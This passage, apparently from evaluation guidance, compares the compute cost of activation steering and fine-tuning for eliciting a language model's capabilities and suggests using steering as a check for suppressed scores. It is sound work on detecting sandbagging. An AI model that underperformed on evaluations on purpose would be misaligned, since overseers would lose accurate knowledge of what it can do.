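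An evaluator with access to the model's weights can't assume that steering will take less compute than fine-tuning. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the activation attack needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while they list 1 to 16 of each for fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because each pass can process a different amount of text, and some of their fine-tuning settings list up to 50 steps.

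An evaluator can sensibly start with strong prompts, tools and repeated attempts on a helpful-only model, then fine-tune the model. Steering is most useful as an extra check during this process, since an unusually large gain would suggest that something was suppressing the default score. If steering doesn't change the score, the evaluator should continue with the other tests.
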